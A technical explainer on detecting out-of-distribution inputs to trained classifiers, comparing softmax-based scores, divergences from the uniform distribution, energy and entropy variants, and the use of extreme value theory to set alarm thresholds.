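# Detecting unfamiliar inputs to a trained classifier with divergence from uniform outputs and extreme value theory

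## How a classifier meets an input it was not trained for

A classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. It ordinarily has no output for "none of these". Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input comes from a different source than the data the classifier was trained on. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey of the field by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), gives the example of a food classifier that receives a user's selfie. The classifier should reject the picture, but without an added check it will label it as a dish. In a self-driving car, the same kind of check would hand control back to the driver when the cameras pick up a scene unlike anything in the training data.

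Many detectors work without retraining the classifier. Some measure how far the classifier's output is from a uniform distribution, in which every class is equally probable. Others use extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small measurements, to estimate how strange an ordinary input can look.

### From a picture to a class

A small network for handwritten digits is enough to show where the difficulty comes from. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained one on MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training digits and 10,000 test digits. An image enters as a grid of grey values and passes through layers of 256 units, each of which forms a weighted sum of its inputs and bends the result with a fixed nonlinear function. The values in the last of these layers form a vector h, the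 penultimate features. A final layer turns h into ten numbers, one per digit, by the linear rule z = Wh + b, where W and b are learned weights. These ten numbers are the logits. The softmax function then converts them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The network's answer is the class with the largest p_k.

A photograph of a cat goes through the same steps. Some of its edges and curves will resemble pen strokes, so some features will respond. Suppose the logits are 5 for "8", 2 for "3" and 0 for each of the other eight digits. Their exponentials are about 148, 7.4 and 1 for each of the other eight, and dividing 148 by the sum of all ten gives "8" a probability of 91%. With a top logit of 6, the probability would be 96%. The probabilities of the ten digits must add up to one, so the classifier can't assign any probability to the input being something else. The probabilities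 also depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to all ten leaves the output unchanged. An input that matches every digit badly can therefore produce the same probabilities as one that matches every digit well.

Real networks behave like this. When Hendrycks and Gimpel gave their digit classifier black-and-white versions of images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, it gave its top digit an average probability of 87%. The average was 91% for random Gaussian noise.

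Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, trace the problem to the closed list of classes, from which the classifier must choose whatever the input is. In one of their examples, a network trained on everyday photographs labels a picture of rocks as a baseball. Adding an "other" class trained on miscellaneous pictures does not fully solve the problem, because nobody can collect examples of every possible input.

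### A score and a threshold

An input is familiar, or in-distribution, if it comes from the distribution that supplied the training data, and unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, if it comes from another. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed telling them apart by taking the maximum softmax probability (MSP) and treating a low value as a warning. The MSP became the baseline for later methods, and the survey by Yang and colleagues dates the field's research from this proposal. The method assumes that unfamiliar inputs tend to get less confident outputs than familiar, correctly classified ones, so it depends on how the scores rank rather than how high they are. Even if a digit classifier's confidence on photographs averages 87%, the MSP can still separate photographs from real digits if nearly all the digits score higher.

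A detector of this kind computes a score S(x) for each input x and compares it with a threshold τ. It accepts the input as familiar if S(x) ≥ τ and flags it otherwise. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, describe the common practice of setting τ so that a high share of familiar data, typically 95%, passes. This requires no unfamiliar examples.

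How good such a detector is depends on how far the two sets of scores overlap. Ten invented scores, five from digits and five from photographs, show the two usual measures at work:

| Input | Maximum softmax probabilities |
|---|---|
| Digits (familiar) | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 |
| Photographs (unfamiliar) | 0.96, 0.80, 0.60, 0.55, 0.40 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the share of familiar inputs accepted against the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted as τ decreases. The area under it equals the chance that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. Here, the digit has the higher score in 21 of the 25 digit–photograph pairs, so the AUROC is 0.84. A detector that guesses at random would get 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1.

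FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% acceptance, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector wrongly accepts at the single threshold where it accepts 95% of familiar ones. With only five digits, the threshold has to accept them all, so it is 0.70, the lowest digit score. Two of the five photographs also pass, so FPR95 is 40%. If the lowest-scoring digit were written a little worse and scored 0.50, the AUROC would fall slightly to 0.76, but FPR95 would double to 80%. The threshold depends on the lowest familiar scores, so a few odd familiar inputs can determine FPR95.

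The definition of FPR95 used here follows Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, which treats familiar inputs as the positive class. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of detectors, treats unfamiliar inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. In the table above that would be 60%, because catching every photograph means rejecting three of the five digits. AUROC is the same under either convention.

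By these measures the MSP baseline did surprisingly well on images. Hendrycks and Gimpel report an AUROC of 95% for separating digits from the black-and-white photographs, despite that 87% average confidence, and 90% for separating them from Gaussian noise. The baseline did less well on text. The AUROC was 75% for a classifier trained on 15 newsgroup topics and then given five others. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text and then given weblogs, it was 61%, not far above chance.

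### Which inputs count as unfamiliar

Zhang and colleagues found no formal definition of "out-of-distribution" in earlier work, so they supplied one. A distribution is out-of-distribution if, for any share of its probability below 100%, some region contains at least that share and the training distribution has practically no probability there. These distributions are over inputs together with their labels. A car labelled "car" has zero probability under a data set of labelled animals, so cars qualify. The definition is strict, because a source that overlaps with the training data in half its cases would not count.

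Researchers distinguish two kinds of change. Semantic shift is a change of class, as when the digit classifier is given a picture of a cat and none of its possible answers is right. Covariate shift is a change of style, as when a classifier trained on handwritten digits is given a typewritten 7. The image looks different from the training examples, but the right answer is still among the classifier's options.

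Unfamiliar inputs also vary in how hard they are to detect. Near OOD inputs closely resemble the training classes, while far OOD inputs plainly differ from them. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, calls inputs near if only their classes are new, and far if their style is also obviously different. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, Zhang and colleagues count CIFAR-100 photographs, which show other objects, as near and MNIST digits as far. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) adds an "adjacent" category for even closer cases, such as the same face with a different expression. The 1,000 classes of photographs in ImageNet-1K are so varied that sorting by meaning becomes too ambiguous, so Zhang and colleagues sort the test sets by how well existing detectors perform on them. Poor scores on the "near" ImageNet sets are therefore partly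 a result of how those sets were chosen.

An input that looks more like the training data to a person is not always harder to detect. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier separated digits from handwritten characters of other alphabets with an AUROC of 96%, compared with 90% for Gaussian noise. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 detection methods and found a similar pattern. In a classifier of skin lesions, which are reddish, one well-known detector had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink marks on the skin, which look more like the lesions, than for black ones.

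Researchers also disagree about what a detector is for. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, call the task "notoriously ill-defined" and describe two rival aims. Earlier researchers mostly tried to find new classes. More recent ones try to find failures, so they count an image as unfamiliar whenever the classifier gets it wrong. Even a new class is hard to define. If a classifier has learned only dogs and vehicles, a cat is a new class, but if the same classifier is described as separating animals from vehicles, the cat is just an unusual animal. Some labels are also hard to separate, because violins and violas look nearly identical in photographs and "frozen dessert" includes "ice cream".

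Researchers disagree just as much about how a classifier should handle a change of style. Zhang and colleagues hold that a blurry dog is still a dog, so a good system should accept the image and classify it correctly. According to a survey by Yang and colleagues, most research takes the same view. The survey makes an exception for cautious applications such as medical imaging, where a model may be expected to refuse anything that departs from its training data. Anthony and colleagues defend that exception because some changes of style hide or distort the cues a diagnosis depends on. They argue that a correct label on such an image is luck and gives no reason to trust the prediction. They concede that there is no universal definition of which corruptions are harmless and which are disqualifying.

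Which detector performs better can depend on whether misclassified images count as familiar. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) compares MSP with GradNorm, the detector that Huang and colleagues proposed. MSP's FPR95 is 27.54% worse than GradNorm's when all ImageNet validation images count as familiar, but 16.55% better when only the correctly classified ones do. Any ranking of detectors therefore needs a statement of what they were supposed to reject, which in most published tests is inputs from new classes.

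Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a score like MSP measures whether the classifier is uncertain about which label to assign, not whether the input comes from outside the training distribution. A digit classifier can be uncertain about a scrawl halfway between a 4 and a 9, even though the scrawl is a familiar kind of input. A cat–dog classifier may confidently label an unfamiliar image of an airplane if the image has features that separate cats from dogs. The objection seems logically right, but only experiments can show how often uncertainty and unfamiliarity differ on real inputs. Li and colleagues themselves describe MSP as still highly competitive on benchmarks.

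### What a detector needs to know

A post hoc method is a detector added to a trained classifier without changing the classifier's weights. This avoids retraining, which is expensive for a large network and sometimes prohibitively so. It also allows the classifier's answers on accepted inputs to stay exactly the same. Post hoc methods differ a good deal in what they require.

The least demanding scores use only the output probabilities. They include the maximum softmax probability (MSP) and the entropy of the output, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. *GEN*, by Liu, Lochman and Zach, proposes a generalised form of entropy that concentrates on the most probable classes. It uses no statistics from the training data, so it can be applied to a closed service that returns only probabilities. The energy score, the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits,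 requires slightly more access because it can't be calculated from the probabilities alone. Adding 10 to every logit raises the score by 10 but leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Other detectors compare an input's features h with those of the training set. The standard example is the Mahalanobis detector, which reacted so differently to red and black ink. It computes the average feature vector of each class and measures how far a new input lies from the nearest average, giving less weight to directions in which the training features vary widely. Computing those averages requires running the training data through the network, and Huang and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of computation for a collection the size of ImageNet.

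Another group of methods uses gradients, the rates at which a quantity changes as the input or the weights change. ODIN, by Liang and colleagues, divides the logits by a large constant, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top probability, and runs the altered image through the network again. The shift tends to raise the top probability more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, which widens the gap between their scores. Liang and colleagues tuned the method's two settings on 1,000 held-out images from each unfamiliar data set, but a deployed system would not normally have such images. GradNorm takes the gradient with respect to the weights of the last layer only, so it needs little extra computation and no tuning.

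### Two ideas for a better score

GradNorm starts from the first of the two ideas, measuring how far the output is from uniform. A familiar input should concentrate the probability on one class, while an unfamiliar one should leave it more evenly spread. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero here when the output is exactly uniform. Unlike MSP, which uses the probability of only one class, the divergence uses all of them. It is unclear how much this extra information helps, since Hendrycks and Gimpel had already tried the divergence in 2016 and noted in a footnote that its detection results were highly correlated with those of MSP.

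The second idea is to model the familiar inputs that look least typical. Bendale and Boult took the correctly classified training images of each class, averaged the vectors that enter the softmax, and measured each image's distance from its class average. They then fitted a Weibull distribution, which comes from extreme value theory, to only the largest distances. The fitted distribution converts a new input's distance into an estimated probability that the input is an outlier for the class the network chose. The same method can apply to other scores, including divergence from uniform. In that case, a model of the tail estimates how low the divergence is likely to fall for familiar inputs. This estimate is needed to set the threshold.

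## What the mathematics says about distance from uniform

A threshold or a tail model is applied to a number, and several formulas can measure "distance from uniform". One is entropy in another form. Others can rank the same two outputs in opposite orders, so the choice of formula can determine which inputs a detector flags.

### Entropy and the two KL divergences

The entropy of an output p over C classes is

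H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

All figures below use natural logarithms. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log C, when all C classes are equally likely. For ten digits, the maximum is 2.30.

For two distributions p and q over the same classes, the KL divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σ_k p_k log(p_k / q_k)

In the Kullback-Leibler divergence between distributions p and q, each class contributes the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under p to its probability under q, weighted by its probability under p. Since the weights come from only one distribution, swapping p and q usually changes the result. An output p therefore has two divergences with the uniform distribution u, which gives each of the C classes probability 1/C.

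If the output comes first, the ratio for each class is C p_k, and the sum splits into two parts:

KL(p‖u) = Σ_k p_k log(C p_k) = log C − H(p)

The number of classes C is fixed for a given classifier, so KL(p‖u) ranks inputs in exactly the reverse order of entropy. Detectors based on the two are therefore the same method, with the same AUROC and FPR95, even if they are reported separately.

If the uniform distribution comes first, every class has the same weight, 1/C:

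KL(u‖p) = −log C − (1/C) Σ_k log p_k

The softmax formula gives log p_k = z_k − log Σ_j exp(z_j). Substituting this expresses the divergence in logits:

KL(u‖p) = log Σ_j exp(z_j) − z̄ − log C

Here z̄ is the average of the C logits. This is the direction from which Huang and colleagues derived GradNorm.

### An input torn between two classes

Two outputs of a four-class classifier show how far the two directions of the divergence can disagree. Output A puts nearly all the probability on one class. Output B splits nearly all of it evenly between two classes and gives the other two a probability of one in a million each.

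| Output | Probabilities | Entropy | KL(p‖u) | KL(u‖p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 1.22 | 2.08 |
| B | 0.499999, 0.499999, 0.000001, 0.000001 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 5.87 |

By KL(p‖u), A is further from uniform and so looks more familiar. By KL(u‖p), B does, and by a wide margin.

The two values differ because the formulas weight improbable classes differently. KL(p‖u) weights each class by its probability, so the last two classes of B, at one in a million each, contribute almost nothing. In KL(u‖p), every class has a weight of one quarter, and each of these two contributes ¼ log(250,000), or about 3.1. If their probabilities fell to one in a billion, KL(u‖p) would rise from 5.87 to 9.32, while KL(p‖u) would stay at 0.69. KL(u‖p) grows without limit as any class probability approaches zero.

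So KL(p‖u) measures how concentrated the classifier's probability is on a single answer, and KL(u‖p) mostly measures how close to zero the probabilities of unlikely answers are. Given the scrawl halfway between a 4 and a 9, a digit classifier may still assign the other eight digits probabilities very close to zero. KL(u‖p) would then be high, and a detector using it would accept the scrawl, which is right if the aim is to catch new kinds of input. The detector would also accept a photograph that happened to match two digits and clash with the rest. We can't tell from the algebra which of these cases is more common.

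### What the energy score adds

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that looks much like KL(u‖p). (The first author is not the Liu who proposed GEN.) With the sign chosen so that higher means more familiar, it is

S(x) = T log Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

where T is a temperature, usually 1. At T = 1 this is the first term of KL(u‖p), so the two are related by

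energy score = KL(u‖p) + z̄ + log C

The only difference between KL(u‖p) and the energy score that varies from input to input is the average logit z̄. Adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy score but not KL(u‖p), because the change in z̄ cancels the change in the energy score.

Liu, Owens and colleagues argue that this constant, which the softmax discards, is useful. The logarithm of the MSP equals the largest logit minus the energy score. Both quantities tend to be higher for familiar inputs, so subtracting one from the other cancels part of the signal. In their example, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 assigned a top probability of 1.0 to a familiar photograph and 0.99 to a picture of a house number. The energy scores were further apart, at 11.19 and 7.11. This shows that the energy score can help, but a single chosen pair isn't enough to tell how often it does.

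They argue on theoretical grounds that training raises the energy score of familiar inputs. The standard training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. Adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change that probability, so the loss doesn't depend on their overall level.

Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, brings the energy score even closer to KL(u‖p). The gradients of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the C logits sum to zero, so ordinary gradient descent never moves the average of the last layer's class weight vectors, while weight decay shrinks that average towards zero. After long enough training, z̄ should therefore be close to zero for every input, and the energy score and KL(u‖p) should rank inputs almost identically. Any advantage the energy score has over the MSP in such a network must come from how it uses the less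 probable classes, since it contains almost no information beyond the probabilities.

*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) uses the largest logit by itself as a score, called MaxLogit. At T = 1, the energy score is at least the largest logit and exceeds it by at most log C.

### Bounded distances and adjustable entropies

Total variation distance is simpler than either KL divergence. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of classes, and for an output and the uniform distribution it equals

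TV(p, u) = ½ Σ_k |p_k − 1/C|

The total variation distance from uniform is 0 for a uniform output and 1 − 1/C for a fully certain one. It is 0.72 for A and 0.50 for B, the same order as with entropy. GradNorm uses the gradient of KL(u‖p), which is p_k − 1/C for each logit. Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* that the part of GradNorm that depends on the output is, up to a constant factor, the total variation distance. Taking the gradient therefore reverses the order that KL(u‖p) gives A and B. KL(u‖p) grows without limit as the probabilities of B's two nearly impossible classes approach 0, whereas in the gradient an improbable class can contribute at most 1/C.

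Rényi entropy has a setting, the order α, that controls how much the improbable classes matter:

H_α(p) = log(Σ_k p_k^α) / (1 − α)

As α approaches 1, the formula approaches ordinary entropy. For very large α, only the highest class probability matters, and the ranking matches that of the MSP. At α = 2, the ranking depends on the sum of the squared probabilities, which Igoe and colleagues tested as a score called VarSum. When α is small, even tiny probabilities contribute noticeably. A still has lower entropy than B at α = 0.4, but B has the lower entropy at α = 0.3.

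GEN, the generalised entropy of Liu and colleagues, uses a different formula for a similar purpose:

G_γ(p) = Σ_k p_k^γ (1 − p_k)^γ, with γ between 0 and 1

The score is −G_γ(p), so a high score again means a familiar-looking input. Each term of G_γ is zero when a class has a probability of exactly 0 or 1 and largest at one half. With a small γ, the term rises very steeply as the probability moves away from 0 or 1. If a two-class classifier's output moves from complete certainty to 99.9% against 0.1%, ordinary entropy rises to about 1% of its maximum, while G_γ with γ = 0.1 rises to 58% of its maximum. At 99% against 1%, the figures are 8% and 72%. Liu and colleagues chose a γ of about 0.1 because they expect familiar inputs to produce outputs very close to certainty and want to detect small departures from it.

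They also show why such a score counts as a distance from uniform. Every smooth, concave entropy G has an associated measure called a Bregman divergence, the gap between the entropy's value at p and a straight-line extrapolation from another point. If that other point is u, and G treats all classes alike, the slope of G is the same for every class. The slope term then vanishes, because the differences p_k − 1/C add up to zero, and what remains is

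D_G(p‖u) = G(u) − G(p)

Putting ordinary entropy into this formula gives log C − H(p), which is KL(p‖u) again.

In practice, GEN sums the terms for only the M largest probabilities. The steepness that makes it sensitive near certainty also inflates the contributions of the smallest probabilities. With γ = 0.1, a class with a probability of one in a million contributes 0.25, compared with a maximum of 0.87 for any class, and 900 such classes would contribute 226. Liu and colleagues found that small random variations among these tiny probabilities could change how GEN ranked outputs. They chose M = 100 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

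Even with four classes, cutting off the sum can reverse the ranking:

| Measure | A | B | More familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.97 | 0.50 | A |
| Total variation from uniform | 0.72 | 0.50 | A |
| Rényi entropy, α = 2 | 0.06 | 0.69 | A |
| Rényi entropy, α = 0.1 | 1.18 | 0.96 | B |
| G_γ, γ = 0.1, all four classes | 2.59 | 2.24 | B |
| G_γ, γ = 0.1, top two classes | 1.33 | 1.74 | A |

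For the entropies and G_γ, a lower value means a more familiar input. When G_γ is computed over all four classes, A's three 1% classes raise it more than B's indecision does, but B's indecision has the larger effect when only the top two classes are counted.

The proof that GEN is a distance from uniform applies to the full sum. After the cut, the sum no longer has its maximum at the uniform output. With 1,000 classes and M = 100, G_γ is about 50 for a uniform output and 63 for an even split over only 100 classes. The practical form of GEN therefore gives its lowest score to an output spread evenly over 100 classes, and scores a perfectly uniform output as somewhat more familiar. This may matter little if real classifiers seldom produce either output, but "distance from uniform" describes the practical form only approximately.

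### Temperature and the number of classes

Dividing all logits by a temperature T before the softmax makes the output flatter when T is above 1 and sharper when it is below. The digit classifier's logits of 5, 2 and eight zeros give a top probability of 91% at T = 1, 53% at T = 2 and 99.7% at T = 0.5. Every distance from uniform shrinks towards zero as T grows, which is how Huang and colleagues explain GradNorm's poorer results at high temperatures.

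Temperature changes the ranking of the scores as well as shrinking them, and only the change in ranking affects AUROC. At T = 2, KL(p‖u) is 0.59 for A and 0.68 for B, the reverse of the order at T = 1. At T = 5, the MSP order also reverses, with 0.454 for A and 0.466 for B. At high temperatures, both KL divergences approach the variance of the logits divided by 2T². B's logits span about 13 units and A's fewer than 5, so B ends up further from uniform by all these measures.

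The GEN paper suggests that rescaling the logits should leave the AUROC of the MSP and the energy score unchanged. The example of A and B shows why this can't hold in general for the MSP, and the paper's supplement contradicts it for both scores. In tests of an ImageNet classifier on four unfamiliar data sets, raising the temperature T from 1 to 2 increased the average AUROC of the MSP from 87.6% to 88.5% but cut that of the energy score from 87.8% to 62.3%. The caption describes an average over six classifiers, but the figures at T = 1 match those for Swin alone, so the result may cover only one classifier. The direction makes sense, because a higher temperature gives the hundreds of low logits a larger share of the sum. Rescaling doesn't affect the AUROC of MaxLogit, since dividing every logit by the same positive number can't change which input has the larger maximum.

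This matters even to someone who never changes the temperature, because developers often adjust it to make a classifier's probabilities match its accuracy and may deliver the classifier with that adjustment built in. The length of the penultimate feature vector h has a similar effect. Since z = Wh + b, doubling h doubles the logits, apart from the fixed term b, which is the same as halving the temperature. An input with unusually large features can therefore get a confident output even if those features don't point toward any particular class. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, identify this as the main weakness of MaxLogit and the energy score on far OOD inputs.

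The number of classes, C, affects both the scale of the distance from uniform and how well it separates a confident output from one split between a few classes. The maximum of KL(p‖u) is 1.39 for four classes and 6.91 for 1,000, so a threshold chosen for one classifier doesn't carry over to another with a different number of classes. If an output is split evenly over m classes, KL(p‖u) equals log(C/m). An even split between two classes is therefore at half the maximum distance when there are four classes, and at 90% of it when there are 1,000. With 1,000 classes, total variation separates the two cases even less, at 0.998 for the two-way split and 0.999 for complete certainty.

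The more classes there are, the less the predicted class counts in KL(u‖p). With 1,000 classes, 999 of the terms in its average concern classes the network did not choose. The score can use any real information those low probabilities carry about how well an input fits, but if they are mostly noise, the score will be mostly noise too. The GEN supplement gives some reason for concern, because the energy score detected unfamiliar inputs better without the lowest logits for five of the six classifiers that Liu and colleagues examined.

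### Comparing with something other than uniform

An output's distance from uniform may not measure how familiar the input is, although a uniform output is a natural way to represent complete ignorance. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues observed that large classifiers have many classes that look alike, so an ordinary image can get a spread-out output. For example, an ImageNet classifier may split its probability between several similar dog breeds because the exact breed is hard to tell.

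If this weakens the MSP, then a score that avoids normalising over classes should improve on it more on large, fine-grained tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues found some support for this. MaxLogit's average AUROC exceeded the MSP's by only 0.14 percentage points on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are easy to tell apart. The gap was 2 points on ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, and almost 10 on Places365, with 365 kinds of scene. The number of classes alone can't explain why the gap was larger on Places365 than on ImageNet. Overlap between the classes might, although the sets of unfamiliar images also differed.

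To check their explanation, they built a detector that compares each output with what is normal for a class. Their method, KL Matching, first runs held-out familiar images through the classifier and groups them by predicted class. The average output of each group becomes a template d_k. No true labels are necessary. For a new input the method computes

min_k KL(p‖d_k)

and flags the input if even the closest template is far away.

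Suppose two of four classes are violins and violas, and the template for violins is (0.55, 0.43, 0.01, 0.01). Output B, split evenly between the two instruments, has a divergence of 0.03 from this template, so KL Matching would accept it, although B is only halfway to the maximum of KL(p‖u). Output A assigns 97% probability to violin and has a divergence of 0.51, because such high confidence is unusual for pictures of violins. With a distance from uniform, greater confidence can only make an input seem more familiar, whereas KL Matching can also flag an output for being too confident.

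Hendrycks and colleagues report that KL Matching and MaxLogit performed similarly, which fits their account of what goes wrong with the MSP. They preferred MaxLogit because it needs no held-out data. KL Matching also takes more computation, since it compares C probabilities with each of C templates. *Predicted Embedding Power Regression for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) notes that this computation grows with the square of the number of classes, which is manageable for 1,000 classes but quickly becomes impractical for tens of thousands. Near OOD inputs also remain hard to detect with KL Matching. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that KL Matching has an AUROC of 91% on iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs, but 71% on SSB-hard, a near OOD set.

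*WeiPer*, by Granz, Heurich and Landgraf, applies KL divergence to activations inside the network instead of class probabilities. Its detector makes a histogram of all the values in an input's penultimate feature vector (512 values in one of the paper's networks), ignoring which feature each value came from. Familiar inputs tend to produce similar histograms, typically with one peak near zero and another at higher values. The detector compares an input's histogram with the average histogram of the training data by adding the KL divergences in both directions. An empty bin could make a divergence infinite, just as a vanishing class probability does for KL(u‖p), so the detector smooths the histogram and adds a small constant to every bin.

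Granz and colleagues build a second histogram from the last layer. A classifier with ten classes has only ten logits, too few for a useful histogram, so they make many copies of each class's weight vector and add random noise to each. With 100 copies of ten vectors, every input gets 1,000 values. The noise can't be too strong, because the useful information lies roughly along the class directions. When they replaced the noisy copies with purely random directions, the AUROC on near OOD inputs for CIFAR-10 fell from 91% to 70%. The final score combines both histogram comparisons with an MSP averaged over the noisy copies.

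WeiPer doesn't use the uniform distribution, but it needs training data and access to the features, and it has six settings to tune. It also ignores which feature produced which value, so an input that activates an unusual combination of features can still have an ordinary histogram of penultimate features. The method was weaker on a vision transformer with fewer penultimate features than classes. Granz and colleagues suspect that individual features in that model have to serve several classes, which would make the histograms noisier.

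### The assumption about unfamiliar inputs

All the scores that measure distance from uniform rely on the assumption that a classifier's outputs are closer to uniform for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. None of the formulas above implies this. Igoe and colleagues point out that the reasoning behind GradNorm depends on the same assumption.

In the GEN paper, Liu and colleagues give a good argument for half of the assumption. Common training losses are lowest when the correct class gets all the probability, so inputs close to the training data should receive confident outputs. But ordinary training includes no unfamiliar inputs, so nothing in the loss pushes their outputs towards uniform. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier gave photographs an average top probability of 87%. For a photograph with that top probability, if the other nine digits share the rest evenly, KL(p‖u) is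 1.63, which is 71% of its maximum.

Distance from uniform can separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs as long as the outputs for familiar inputs lie further from uniform. But when an unfamiliar input gets a near-certain output, as happens in practice and in constructed cases, changing the formula helps little, because KL(p‖u), KL(u‖p), total variation and the full GEN sum all give complete certainty the most familiar score possible. If a photograph and a digit produce exactly the same probabilities, any score computed from those probabilities alone is the same for both.

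## What the mathematics says about tails and thresholds

Whatever the scoring formula, the operator must choose a threshold above which the detector raises an alarm. Suppose the operator of a digit classifier will accept one false alarm per 1,000 digits. With 100,000 held-out digits, the operator can set the threshold at the score that 100 of them exceed. If there are only 500, the right threshold is probably higher than every score in the sample. Engineers face the same problem when they choose the height of a dike that must hold back waves higher than any on record. Extreme value theory estimates such levels from the shape of the tail, the part of a distribution beyond some high value.

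In this section, a high score means the input looks unfamiliar, as with entropy. Low values of KL(p‖u) and the MSP suggest an unfamiliar input, so the same methods apply to their negatives.

### Two limit theorems

Take n independent scores from one distribution F, and let M_n be the largest. M_n drifts upwards as n grows, so its distribution can settle down only after rescaling, which means subtracting some number b_n and dividing by some positive number a_n. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem concerns what the rescaled maximum can settle down to. If its distribution converges to a limit that isn't concentrated on a single point, the limit belongs to the generalized extreme value (GEV) family:

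G(x) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(x − b)/a]^(−1/ξ) }

The formula applies where the expression in square brackets is positive. At ξ = 0 it becomes exp{−exp[−(x − b)/a]}. Here b sets the location, a the scale and ξ the shape.

The theorem resembles the central limit theorem, under which averages approach a normal distribution, but it doesn't guarantee that a limit exists. In *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) note that a large majority of well-known distributions have one. The number of coin tosses needed to get a head has no such limit, because its whole-number steps remain too coarse even far into the tail.

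The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem describes all the values above a high threshold t instead of the single largest. It covers the same distributions, since the two conditions are equivalent, as Bücher and Zhou (2018) explain in *A horse racing between the block maxima method and the peak-over-threshold approach*. As t approaches the upper end of the distribution, the excess Y = X − t of a score X above t comes to follow a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD):

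P(Y > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

At ξ = 0 this becomes exp(−y/σ). The scale σ depends on t, but ξ is the same number as in the GEV.

The generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) for scores above a high threshold t follows from the generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution for maxima. The chance that n independent scores all stay below x is F(x)^n, which for high x is close to exp{−n[1 − F(x)]}. Equating this with the GEV formula gives n[1 − F(x)] ≈ [1 + ξ(x − b)/a]^(−1/ξ). Dividing the right-hand side at x = t + y by its value at x = t gives the approximate chance that a score above t exceeds t + y. This is the GPD's tail probability, (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), with σ = a + ξ(t − b).

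### The shape of the tail

If ξ is negative, the tail stops at t − σ/ξ. If ξ is zero, the tail falls off exponentially, and if ξ is positive, it falls off more slowly, as a power of the distance. Bücher and Zhou list ξ = −1 for the uniform distribution, 0 for the normal and 1/ν for Student's t with ν degrees of freedom. The differences matter most far above the threshold. With σ = 1, the chance that an excess is above 5 is zero for ξ = −0.3, 0.7% for ξ = 0 and 4.7% for ξ = 0.3.

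Entropy can't exceed log C, so its limit can't be a heavy tail (ξ > 0), which gives some probability to every level, however high. An exponential-type limit is still possible, because some bounded distributions thin out extremely fast near their upper end. The energy score's formula has no upper bound. Fixed weights and a fixed range of pixel values confine the score to a finite interval, but that interval may be too wide to be useful.

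A fit to real scores can still produce a positive ξ for entropy, because the fit describes the scores a little above t without using the ceiling. The fitted ξ can also differ from its theoretical limit. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, note that the tail of the normal distribution approaches its limit so slowly that fits to normal data give a negative ξ in practice. They still consider the GPD flexible enough to be useful, provided it extrapolates well to the levels an application needs.

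### From held-out scores to an alarm level

Each theorem leads to a way of estimating a tail. The block maxima method divides the scores into blocks, keeps the highest score in each and fits a GEV to those. Peaks over threshold keeps every score above t and fits a GPD to the excesses. Block maxima suit data recorded by year, such as river levels, but held-out images have no natural blocks. If two of the highest scores fall into the same block, the method discards one of them.

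Bücher and Zhou find that neither peaks over threshold nor block maxima is better in general, although peaks over threshold has a reputation for greater efficiency. When the two methods converge at the same rate, block maxima typically give estimates with less variance and more bias. An alarm level is a quantile, and they prefer peaks over threshold for estimating quantiles from dependent data. *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues, 2025) uses peaks over threshold in its detector because block maxima proved sensitive to the number and size of the blocks.

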